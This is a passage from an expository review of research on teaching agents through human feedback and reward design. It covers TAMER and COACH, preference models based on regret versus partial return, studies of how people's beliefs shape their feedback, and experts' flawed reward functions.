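One of the researchers then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to do five things, such as following a ball or alternating between a ball and a cylinder. COACH learned each in under two minutes, using hand-built image features based on the colours of the two objects. TAMER learned three of the five. It tended to forget what it had learned earlier, and praise could even make it drop the behaviour being praised. In one case, the trainer had rewarded the robot heavily for staying still near the ball, and a single weaker reward for the same behaviour later made it drive off. If the agent predicts a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for moving, a reward of 1 for staying lowers that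 prediction, possibly below 3, in which case the agent moves. Praise that weakens over time can therefore undo TAMER's training even when the trainer makes no mistake.

### Learning from a camera image in Minecraft

The robot needed its hand-made features because a camera image contains thousands of numbers, and a few button presses can't teach an agent which of them matter. Deep COACH, which Arumugam and colleagues tested on the gold block and patrol tasks, makes four changes to address this problem.

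Before people train the agent, a neural network called an image encoder learns to compress images of the room into 100 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. It learns from 10,000 images that an agent collected by acting at random. Arumugam and colleagues then freeze the encoder, so the trainer's feedback adjusts only a small second network. This network has two layers of at most 30 units and uses the 100 numbers to choose between walking forward, turning left and turning right.

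The agent also reuses each piece of feedback. Each press ends a window of up to ten steps, which the agent adds to a store that it repeatedly samples for learning. The last step in a window has a weight of 1, the step before it 0.35, and the one before that 0.12, so a press applies mainly to the last two or three steps.

Old windows come from an earlier policy, so the agent multiplies each step by an importance weight, which is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the agent took it. An action that was 30% likely then and is 60% likely now gets a weight of 2.

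The fourth change, entropy regularisation, keeps pushing the policy towards equal probabilities for all three actions. The agent always takes the most probable action, so a little criticism can change its choice when the probabilities are 36%, 32% and 32%, but when one action has 98%, the trainer might press "bad" many times and see no difference. Arumugam and colleagues expected a trainer who saw no effect to get frustrated and give up. They also decided not to have the agent choose actions at random according to their probabilities, although the theory behind importance weights requires this, because trainers would have found its behaviour too hard to interpret. The result is easier to teach but no longer has COACH's guarantee of convergence.

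The two authors who trained the agents slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed so they had time to react. Over five trials of the walk to the gold block, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned within a few attempts to reach the block consistently. The original COACH, which had the same encoder but a simpler policy, sometimes got stuck repeating a single action whatever the trainer did.

The two deep methods performed differently on the patrol task. Over three runs of 500 steps, Deep COACH learned to circle the room clockwise. It sometimes cut across the middle, but usually recovered. Deep TAMER kept to the edge but stopped often, and in some runs it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. This was partly because it spread each signal over several recent actions. When these included both a left and a right turn, the agent could end up turning back and forth. The trainers gave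 Deep COACH fewer than 100 signals on each task. Most of the early signals were criticism, and the trainers gave fewer signals as the agent improved.

These results show that so little feedback can be enough to teach an agent to patrol from images, a task for which the obvious corner reward fails. They are much weaker evidence about which method a member of the public should use. The trainers' feedback faded, but they knew how Deep COACH interprets feedback, so this is no evidence that other people's would fade. Arumugam and colleagues chose the settings by "prolonged but informal tuning" and did not test the four changes one at a time. They suggested that future tests with non-experts compare the two deep methods on how easy and satisfying they are to use, as well as on results.

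### What untrained teachers achieve

Thomaz and Breazeal had already studied untrained people teaching a simulated robot in a game called Sophie's Kitchen. The teachers gave more praise than criticism and changed their approach as they formed an idea of how the robot learned. They also used rewards to point the robot towards what it should do next. This is a problem for all the algorithms above, which assume that feedback concerns something the agent has already done. Thomaz and Breazeal therefore added a separate guidance channel that lets the teacher narrow down the robot's next choice.

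Suay (2016) tested a method of this kind by giving 31 people ten minutes each to train a humanoid robot with rewards and guidance. Six of the participants called themselves experts in robotics. The robot had to clear small, randomly moving toy bugs off a table. It could pick up a bug, sweep one towards the pick-up spot or wait, and it distinguished 100 positions of the nearest bug.

Ten minutes was not enough for participants to teach the robot the task, although people who knew how the algorithm worked managed it in the same time. Even in the best case, the robot had learned the right action for only about 22% of the positions. Some participants saw no progress and stopped giving rewards, or changed what they rewarded to see if that helped. This made the signal less consistent when the robot needed more feedback. Participants' satisfaction with the robot was almost unrelated to how well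 it had learned (a correlation of 0.16).

The poor results were largely due to the algorithm, which treated each position separately, so praise for picking up a bug in one place taught the robot nothing about the place next to it. The robot had to learn 300 combinations of position and action, but ten minutes is only long enough for about 67 pick-ups or 120 sweeps. The participants gave feedback as intended, mostly praising correct actions and criticising wrong ones. They got better results with another method, in which the robot asked for help when unsure and they told it which action to take.

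Wang had much more success with crowd workers by giving the agent more prior knowledge. The agent already knew the map and the objects on it, and it assumed that the task matched one of a limited set of temporal logic formulas, such as "eventually reach the table" or "avoid the table until you reach the charger". At each step it took an action that was correct under about half of the remaining formulas, so that it would learn as much as possible from the trainer's reaction. The agent gave a formula a strike each time it conflicted with the feedback and kept the formulas with the fewest strikes, so a few wrong presses did not rule out the correct formula.

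Twenty people each taught four simple tasks. In 63 of the 80 sessions, the agent learned a formula whose behaviour would earn at least 90% positive feedback from a perfect trainer. The task "start at the fridge and stay there" caused the most trouble. When the agent started somewhere else, some people praised it for approaching the fridge. They were rewarding improvement, as the dog trainers had, but the algorithm treated their praise as a label for a correct action and learned the wrong task.

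Another twenty people taught longer missions, such as patrolling between the table and the fridge. They broke each mission into steps, for example "go to the table", "go to the fridge" and "go to the table and then to the fridge", and taught one step at a time. On each of the five missions, more than 60% of participants succeeded by the same 90% standard, even though 32.7% of the signals (4,739 of 14,505) were wrong. If errors that common were random, each signal would carry at most about 0.09 bits, and the agent would need about eleven times as many signals as from a perfect trainer. But Wang counted a signal as wrong if it disagreed with the formula for the task, so praise for getting closer could count as an error. Some of the 32.7% may be a sensible way of teaching that the algorithm didn't account for.

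In simulation, neither TAMER nor COACH could learn these missions. The comparison favours Wang's method, because its set of formulas was built for such tasks. It also shows how much a person can teach with simple buttons when someone has prepared a suitable vocabulary.

Breaking a mission into steps takes skill. Wang asked a separate group to write the steps on paper, and their lists averaged 1.2 entries per mission that the researchers couldn't interpret as something to train, such as "learn the geography of the home". Another group was told after each choice whether their steps were adequate, and took 1.55 fewer unnecessary steps on their fifth mission than on their first. In the main study, only 63.4% of the breakdowns contained every step the agent needed, though people often succeeded anyway.

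Choosing where to test the agent mattered too. In the study of simple tasks, people who succeeded at three or four tasks moved the agent to a new starting place 21 times on average, and the others nine times. Many participants had neglected this part of teaching. Wang then changed the program so that the agent did it, moving itself to a place where the remaining formulas disagreed.

Wang also let a person teach by speech. The system converted commands and reactions into text and then into formulas, and a home robot learned four missions in 35 minutes. The trainer gave feedback such as "Good job!" and "Keep going!", but also instructions such as "Turn right!". Only one person took part, so the trial shows little more than that the system can work. Wang cites a stronger reason to let people give instructions: in an experiment by Krening and Feigh, participants had a better experience teaching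 an agent with advice about actions than with critique.

### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

Every method in which the trainer decides when to stop depends on the trainer noticing whether the agent has improved. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat tested this in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) with 280 people recruited online. The participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with lava, and gave corrections instead of praise by marking the moves where they would have done something else. The program then offered them whichever of several ready-made policies agreed best with their corrections. Most participants saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep, five times.

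The updates often made the agent worse. In a group that had to accept every update, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the grid where the person had given the corrections, but only 65% improved its average score over 18 different grids. Solomon and colleagues had warned everyone that an update could make the agent worse, but when one lowered the average score, people who compared the two policies on the original grid chose correctly only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. Those who saw a grid on which the two policies' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

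People nevertheless felt that the original grid showed them more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent. Similarly, a trainer who praises a patrolling agent in one room and watches it improve there gets a strong impression of success but little evidence of how the agent will behave in the next room.

Showing people a more revealing grid is a good remedy, but Solomon and colleagues could find that grid only because they already had the scoring rule. A system still learning what its user wants would have to look for places where the old and new policies behave differently, without knowing which differences matter to the user. The updates in the study also came from six finished policies, so it tested how well people judge changes but did not test whether their corrections could train an agent from scratch.

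## Controlled studies of what people's feedback means

If an agent gets worse after someone corrects it, the person may have been wrong, or the algorithm may have misinterpreted the correction. In ordinary use it is hard to tell which, because only the user knows the goal, and researchers cannot separate people's aims from their mistakes by watching their behaviour. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning people a goal and changing something else. If people's feedback then changes, it depends on more than the goal, and an algorithm that attributes it to the goal alone will learn the wrong thing.

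### Feedback from people who think the ground is slippery

Most learning methods assume that the user and the agent agree about how the environment works. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang ran a randomised trial with 211 people to test what happens when the user's understanding of the environment changes. Participants helped plan routes for a character called Elfie, who had to reach a cookie on a 6-by-12 grid without falling off a cliff. They never saw Elfie walk, so they couldn't find out whether a route was safe.

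Participants first saw pictures of two landscapes, one of dry grass and one of ice, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of them. As a baseline, everyone rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along a cliff edge and drew some routes. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a message about the terrain. Half the messages said that the ground was stable and the edges were safe, and half said that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. None of the messages recommended a route.

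After rating the risk again, each participant gave three kinds of feedback in random order, on five maps each:

- comparisons, in which they chose the better of two routes;
- corrections, in which they dragged points on a planned route;
- interventions, in which they placed up to five obstacles, each of which stopped the plan at that point and forced a new one.

For every map, the researchers had calculated a direct route, which was best on stable ground, and a cautious route, which was best on ground where Elfie might slip off an edge. They scored feedback by which kind of route it favoured.

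They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the message's effect on feedback came from changing people's beliefs about slipping. They multiplied the message's effect on the risk rating (a) by the change in feedback associated with a higher rating among people who read the same message (b). The table gives the results in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean more caution.

| Effect of the "slippery" message | Grass | Ice |
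|---|---|---|
| On perceived risk (a) | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Feedback per unit of perceived risk (b) | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| On feedback, through perceived risk (a × b) | 0.59 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.92) | 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55) |
| On feedback, by other routes | 0.48 | 0.66 |

The last two rows add up to a total message effect of about one standard deviation in each landscape, although the goal never changed. This total is convincing because the messages were randomly assigned. The split between the two rows is less certain because people's beliefs were not randomly assigned. The "other routes" could include beliefs that a single five-point question failed to capture, or participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

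People who expect a slippery edge predictably keep away from it, and this expectation shifted all three kinds of feedback, with no significant difference between them. This matters for learning methods because a false belief about the ground is then a consistent bias, which an agent cannot detect by checking one kind of feedback against another. If the ground was actually firm, the agent would conclude with some confidence that the user disliked edges.

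Almost all participants (97%) were affiliated with Arizona State University, and their average age was 20. About 71% had little familiarity with AI, though a quarter were majoring in computer science. Real misconceptions are usually subtler than "the ground is extremely slippery". The trial also didn't train an agent, so it doesn't measure how much harm the distorted feedback would do. Seeing Elfie walk safely along an edge might have corrected people's beliefs, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious user may never let the agent try the action that would prove them wrong.

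### What people judge when they compare two clips

Even someone who understands the environment perfectly can judge a clip in more than one way. The usual formula adds up the rewards within each clip, a total called the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible, which they call regret. If actions have predictable effects, then

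regret = V\*(start) − [reward in the clip + V\*(end)]

where V\* is the return from behaving as well as possible from that point on.

Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away and picks up a coin worth a reward of 1.

| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best possible return afterwards | Regret |
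|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−5) = 0 |
| Away from the goal, with a coin | −1 | −7 | −5 − (−8) = 3 |

With β = 1, the partial-return formula predicts that 73% of people will choose the clip with the coin, while the regret formula predicts that 95% will choose the other clip. Without the coin, both clips earn −2, so partial return predicts an even split, even though the clip that goes the wrong way has a regret of 4. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) makes this point about a similar pair. Knox and his co-authors also describe a car speeding towards a brick wall and another that has just escaped a crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the first car because it has not yet lost any reward.

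Knox and colleagues tested which formula fits real answers. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk and taught them the rules of a delivery game, stating every reward as a sum of money. The players drove a van around a 10 by 10 grid with coins, roadblocks and sheep, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

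Regret predicted the answers better than partial return, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, where guessing would give 0.69. A loss of 0.57 is equivalent to giving each chosen clip a 57% chance, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing, so regret still leaves much of what people chose unexplained. With about 18 to 90 answers, methods based on regret also produced nearly optimal behaviour more often than those based on partial return. With about 180 or more, both did so every time.

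This may also explain why the agent learned Enduro so well from the contractors' answers. Answers based on regret would reflect progress towards overtaking another car, which partial return leaves out.

Partial return has a further weakness when clips are equally long and the agent can end the task by reaching a goal. If every step's reward rises from −1 to +1, two clips of two steps each both gain 4, so the predicted answers stay the same. But the agent now does best by never reaching the goal. The earlier result that noisy comparisons determine the reward holds here only because the comparisons include clips of different lengths. Knox and his co-authors proved that enough comparisons based on regret always determine which policies are best, even if the user never makes a mistake.

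Using regret takes more computation, because the program must work out the best behaviour for each reward it considers. It is also harder for the user, who has to recognise good decisions as well as good outcomes. A night watchman can do this for a patrol, but a chess beginner who sees a player give up a queen may not know whether it was a blunder or a winning sacrifice.

### Training people to answer as the algorithm expects

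When people's answers don't fit the formula, researchers can change the formula or try to change the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change the answers in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the same delivery game. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They showed some participants each clip's partial return or regret, taught others to calculate one of these figures, and for others changed only the wording of the question. Control groups were asked "Which path do you prefer?" The reworded question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

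| Intervention | People per group | Did answers move significantly towards the formula? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figure for each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes, for both | Yes, for both |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes, for both | For regret only |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | 10 | For partial return only | Yes, for both |
| Rewording the question | 9 | For partial return only, and slightly | Yes, for both |

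Showing people the figures is only a proof of concept, because calculating them requires the reward that the agent is trying to learn. Training people is more practical, but it made sessions about twice as long. People who learned to calculate regret in one game and then had to learn another game reported more trouble concentrating, and their answers moved no closer to the regret formula. Their answers also had less room to move closer, because in the new game untrained people's answers fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted partial return.

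Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but the effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider both the rewards in the clip and where the van ended up. Instead, it moved their answers significantly towards regret, which is a different measure in that game.

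These results come from people who understood the game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded 19 of 49 participants from the teaching experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment for poor understanding or inattention. A product for the public could not exclude more than half its users.

A more basic objection is that this approach fits the user to the algorithm. The paper answers that it changes how people express what they want, but not what they want. It adds that a formula that describes people less well may still be worth teaching if it makes learning faster or comes with guarantees. This argument is reasonable for paid annotators, who already follow written guidelines, but harder to justify for someone teaching a robot at home, who would have to learn a way of answering that suits the software. Someone who learned to answer by partial return would also have to choose the car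 that is about to hit the wall. Because the experiments assigned everyone's goal, they could not show whether the training would make people leave out things they cared about.

The paper also suggests deliberately collecting both kinds of answer. Judgements of outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing, and judgements of decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake. To use both, the program needs information about which kind of judgement each answer expresses, so the data should include the wording of the question.

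### What people think the agent can do

Regret compares a clip with the best possible behaviour, but a user may doubt that the agent can behave that well. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues illustrate this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one.

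Suppose a safe trip along the cliff is worth 10, the long road is worth 6 and a fall is worth −100. The cliff road is then the better choice only if the car falls on less than 3.6% of trips. A user who expects perfect driving will choose the clip of the cliff road. If a car trained on such answers falls on one trip in ten, the user has taught it to take a road that is worth −1 on average, even though they had the right goal and understood the road correctly.

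Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the best possible behaviour in the regret formula with the behaviour the user expects from the agent. In a study, they used simple priming to influence people's beliefs about an agent's abilities, and people's preferences changed significantly. The dog trainers' praise in the earlier experiment depended on what the dog had done before, which suggests that people also take an agent's past behaviour into account.

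In theory, the ideal beliefs for a user to hold are those that lead to answers that train the best agent. Assuming perfect behaviour is ideal if the agent can learn any policy and the user gives unlimited answers without error, but often not if answers are few or the agent is limited. In simulations, users whose beliefs were closest to the ideal usually produced the best results. But working out the ideal can require knowing in advance how training will turn out, which neither users nor developers know. Showing people what similar agents achieved after training might help, though it would add another influence on their answers.

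### Telling people what the robot is uncertain about

The studies so far show that people's answers depend on things the algorithm leaves out. Another possible remedy is to ask better questions, in particular by telling people what the agent still needs to learn. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested this with a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee. The arm should keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from people and laptops. Someone guiding the arm by hand has trouble attending to all four requirements at once, so their demonstrations may keep the mug level but pass the laptop at varying distances.

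If a feature, such as the distance to the laptop, varies little between demonstrations, the person was probably controlling it. If it varies a lot, they either didn't care about it or didn't attend to it. A language model first removes features unlikely to matter, such as the distance to an apple. The method then compares how much each remaining feature varies with how much it varies in simulated demonstrations where the demonstrator did or did not control it. Finally, the robot displays a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and requests more demonstrations. When learning from these, it gives more weight to the feature it named.

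Twelve people with moderate experience of robots tried three versions. The robot only requested demonstrations in the first, showed its current behaviour beforehand in the second, and named the feature in the third. The researchers scored each learned reward by the true quality of the movements it ranked highest, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst movements in the test set. The score rose by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it only requested demonstrations and by 0.016 when it first showed its behaviour.

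The difference between the versions was statistically significant but small, and much of it came from the weighting. When the researchers applied the same weighting in every version, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the score by 0.017. After an explanation, most people said they had focused on the named feature, whereas after watching the robot they often misjudged which feature was the problem. Neither their workload nor their preferences differed significantly. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. One person who preferred watching found it easier to fix a path they had seen than to start afresh.

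In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks for comparisons instead of more demonstrations. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the features people controlled, discards what it inferred about the features they neglected, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. The information-gain method of Bıyık and colleagues then selects clips that differ in the neglected features, because the robot is still uncertain about those features.

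The study tested the two parts of this idea separately and together. Another twelve people (average age 24) used ordinary and corrected starting beliefs, each with and without a sentence naming the neglected feature. In each of these four conditions, they answered ten questions about simulator clips for each of two tasks.

| Starting beliefs | Message naming the feature | Gain in learned reward over the basic version (d) | Workload, out of 100 | Average rank (1 = favourite) |
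|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | – | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Corrected | No | 1.36 | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 1.55 | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Corrected | Yes | 5.84 | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Each part improved the learned reward significantly, and the two together did much better than either alone. The d of 5.84 is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains across participants, so it mostly reflects how consistent the gain was. Participants had little room to differ because they all had the same four goals and started from the same simulated demonstrations, and the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features.

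The messages also made the questions easier to answer, clarified their purpose and reduced the workload. They did not significantly improve people's sense that the questions covered what the robot needed to learn, nor were the differences in ranking significant. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked weighing them all. Simulations support the concern about priority. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the messages helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the rest.

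The two studies favour comparisons over repeated demonstrations for filling in what a user left out. People rated the physical demand of comparisons at 3.8 out of 100, against 31.7 for guiding the arm in the earlier study, although the difference in overall workload was not significant. Neither study tested what happens when the robot names a feature the user doesn't care about. Both told participants that all four features mattered, so a message about the laptop could only remind them of a goal they already had. A user with no view about the laptop might take the message as a hint that distance from it matters and start choosing clips accordingly. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters, which would reduce this risk.

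### Asking for "softer" or "smaller steps"

In all these studies, people can only react to behaviour the robot shows them. But a user who sees a household robot stamp across the floor at night often knows exactly what should change. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) lets people ask for such changes, for example softer movements or smaller steps.

The agent's builders first rank recorded clips by each attribute, such as softness. From these rankings, a program learns to score any clip on each attribute. It learns much as a reward model learns from preferences, except that each label records which clip is softer, for example, rather than which is better. In one version of the method, the program then learns a reward function that takes a target score for each attribute and rewards behaviour that matches it. The user watches the agent and asks for more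 or less of an attribute until the behaviour is right.

The method learned nine attributes across four tasks from about 200 labelled clips. Around ten pieces of feedback were then enough to produce the desired behaviour, compared with hundreds of comparisons for the 2017 method. The saving is plausible because each request specifies both what to change and in which direction. If each request halves the remaining range of one attribute, ten requests can place two attributes within 1/32 of their ranges. The count of ten excludes the builders' 200 labels, but later users can share those. An ordinary reward model, by contrast, reflects one set of preferences.

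This only works for qualities that someone has named and labelled, and it assumes that users and builders mean the same thing by a word. A builder may have ranked clips for softness by how smoothly the robot moves, while the user wants quieter footsteps. Even a shared vocabulary would not remove the problem that Shaheen and colleagues found. A user who wrongly believes the floor is slippery may well ask for smaller steps, and a robot that does exactly what they ask will take needlessly small steps.

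## Controlled studies of people writing goals and reward functions

In the studies described so far, people answered questions or reacted to an agent's behaviour, and an algorithm inferred what they wanted. Writing a goal or reward function gives people more control over what the agent pursues, but they have to foresee how the agent will act on it. Researchers who train agents write goals and reward functions regularly, so their results are a useful benchmark for everyone else's.

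### How well experts write rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then gave 30 people an hour each to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty. Most were doctoral students, and seven were undergraduates. Passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to count as an expert.

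The grid has food in one corner, water in another and some walls. At each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one each for a step on which the agent is

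- hungry and thirsty;
- hungry only;
- thirsty only;
- neither.

The numbers 0, 0, 1, 1 reproduce the score exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from them. Even so, 97% of participants added hints, and 53% submitted a reward that did not encode the task, meaning that in some layouts the policy that maximised it got a lower true score than was possible. Of the submitted rewards, 83% worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners.

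The main mistake was to judge each situation separately. Most participants (83%) ranked the four situations from worst to best and gave them numbers to match, but only 30% mentioned that an agent adds the numbers up over time.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The participant therefore set the reward to −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water and the agent gets thirsty ten steps after each drink, which is the average. An agent that does the task walks to the food (nine steps at 0.3), eats once (1), walks back thirsty (nine steps at −1) and drinks (0.3). It collects −5 in 20 steps, or −0.25 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking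 never eats, but collects 0.3 per step.

| Reward (both, hungry only, thirsty only, neither) | Doing the task, per step | Drinking forever, per step |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 0.3, −0.35, 1 (submitted) | −0.25 | 0.3 |
| −1, 0, −0.35, 1 (a natural patch) | −0.4 | 0 |
| −0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1 (submitted by someone else) | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (the true score) | 0.05 | 0 |

Removing the reward for being hungry but not thirsty doesn't fix the first reward function, because the penalty for being hungry and thirsty still outweighs what the agent gains from the trip. The participant who submitted the third reward function had described this problem aloud, saying that an agent would collect reward at the water instead of looking for food. Their reward function works when the corners are neighbouring but fails when they are opposite.

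Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues report that 68% of participants (15 of the 22 whose results they could assess) overfitted in this way. They counted a reward as overfitted if an earlier attempt by the same person beat it by at least 2% of the highest conceivable score with at least one of three standard algorithms. That threshold is low, but some gaps were much larger. One participant tried a reward that scored about 138,000 over training with one algorithm, then submitted another that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

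A larger computer experiment supports the finding. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them, and changing only the discount factor produced an almost unrelated ranking. So when an agent learns well, the designer has evidence that the reward function works with those settings, but much less evidence that it works with others.

Similar mistakes appear in published work. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions from research on self-driving cars. Of the nine they could test, seven gave a higher return to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. All eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues recommend choosing two outcomes that everyone would rank the same way and comparing the total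 reward for each, which can be done without training an agent. A non-expert could judge the outcomes, but someone would have to add up the rewards.

### Goals and rewards from people without AI expertise

People might find it easier to state a goal than to write a reward, since everyday requests often describe an end result. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested this with participants recruited online, who watched a video of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks or a self-driving car that collected a passenger and charged its battery. They then specified the behaviour as a goal and as a reward. For the goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase". For the reward, they filled in a table of points for taking each action while each fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding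 the suitcase.

Rani and colleagues call a specification correct if no behaviour satisfies it better than the one in the video. A correct specification can still be underspecified. For example, a reward table full of zeros gives every behaviour the same reward. A specification is overspecified if it singles out the right behaviour but a shorter specification would too. They measure length by the number of facts in a goal or non-zero entries in a reward table.

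They ran the writing task in three versions.

| Version | Specifications of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original videos, three tasks | 45, from 15 people | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that highlighted facts becoming false, three tasks | 15, from 5 people | 73% | 67% |
| Points for facts alone, without actions, suitcase task only | 15, from 15 people | 67% | 67% |

In the first version, people often wrote goals as if they were describing the whole video. They listed both "the robot is holding the suitcase" and where the suitcase ended up, although the robot had put it down by then, so no final state could satisfy both. This mistake matters less in a reward table, which can give points for holding the suitcase as well as for delivering it. Once the videos made clear which facts had stopped being true, people wrote goals about as well as they wrote rewards.

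The 47% includes the 9% of rewards that were correct but underspecified, so 38% singled out the right behaviour. Overspecification was much more common than underspecification in all three versions. Overspecifying is usually the safer error, because extra detail may rule out a clever solution but doesn't leave the agent free to do something unwanted.

Another 15 people did the reverse task, reading a goal or reward and picking the matching behaviour from three videos. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. This suggests that users could catch many errors in a specification by checking it against videos, though a real system would have to choose videos that expose those errors.

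Goals were easier to write than rewards, even where they were no more accurate. In the first version, participants took 82 seconds on average to write a goal and 149 seconds to write a reward. They rated the mental demand at 9.4 out of 20 for goals and 12.7 for rewards, and most (87%) found goals easier to specify.

These results challenge the common assumption that ordinary people can't write rewards, but they are preliminary. Ten correct answers from 15 people are consistent with a true rate from about 38% to 88%, and the second version had only five participants. Five of the 15 people in the first version had taken an AI course. The tasks had only six or seven facts and no randomness, and the agent could not get stuck in a loop. The experts' rewards in Hungry-Thirsty failed because their agents could collect points indefinitely, so the matching figures of 47% don't show that novices write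 rewards as well as experts do. Participants also copied a behaviour they had just seen, whereas a user at home has to imagine it first.

### Writing a reward for one place at a time

A reward has to work in every environment the agent enters, and a change that fixes the agent's behaviour in one can spoil it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment and had the robot combine them. The robot treats each written reward as evidence about what the person wants, as in inverse reward design.

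Suppose a robot behaves well in the kitchen if the weight for passing close to a vase is between −2 and −10, and well in the hall if it is between −5 and −20. A user might choose −3 for the kitchen and −15 for the hall. Neither number works in both rooms, but the robot can infer from the two choices that the true weight probably lies between −5 and −10, the range that does.

Ratner and colleagues compared setting a separate reward for each environment with setting one reward for all of them. Thirty Mechanical Turk workers set rewards for a grid world, and 60 did so for a simulated robot arm near a person and a vase. The workers adjusted sliders until the agent followed a path the researchers had drawn. The separate method took 51% less time on average, and agents using the resulting rewards in new environments had 70% less regret. The workers also found the separate method much easier.

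Further experiments showed that the benefit depends on how the task is divided among environments. The separate method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With two kinds, the task was easy with either method, and with all five, each environment was as hard as the whole task. The saving in time was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. A household may well suit this method, since no single room contains everything a robot must handle, but someone must still supply the features behind the sliders.

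### Showing the designer where a reward fails

In the earlier study of harmful updates, the researchers needed the true score to find revealing grids. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, found a way to choose revealing environments for the designer without the true score. Their system keeps a range of rewards that fit what the designer has written so far. It then proposes the environment in which the designer's next revision should most reduce the system's uncertainty about the reward.

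In tests with simulated designers, the system tended to find failures even though it doesn't search for them directly. In one example, the current reward caused a crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars. An engineer looking for hard cases would probably have tried crowded roads first, but a rule that tried crowded roads first often proposed similar scenes that the reward already handled.

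Fourteen robotics experts from the authors' institution then wrote rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into another lane. They revised the rewards over four rounds, with each new environment chosen by the system, by the crowded-road rule or at random. In environments held back for testing, rewards written with the system's help led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and driving off the road. In some of the system's most useful proposals, the car committed no violation but narrowly avoided a collision, which a person watching would notice but a list of violations would miss.

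The method needs a simulator and a large collection of realistic environments, and the designer still has to revise the weights. Only experts did this in the study. An untrained user could probably tell that the car was driving badly, but might not know which weight to change.

### A score for a reward

Designers could also check their numbers against an expert's judgement before training anything. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the trajectory alignment coefficient for this purpose. A person who knows the task compares pairs of trajectories, and a program checks whether the reward ranks each pair in the same way:

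σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Adding potential-based hints doesn't change it, provided the trajectories in each pair start from the same place.

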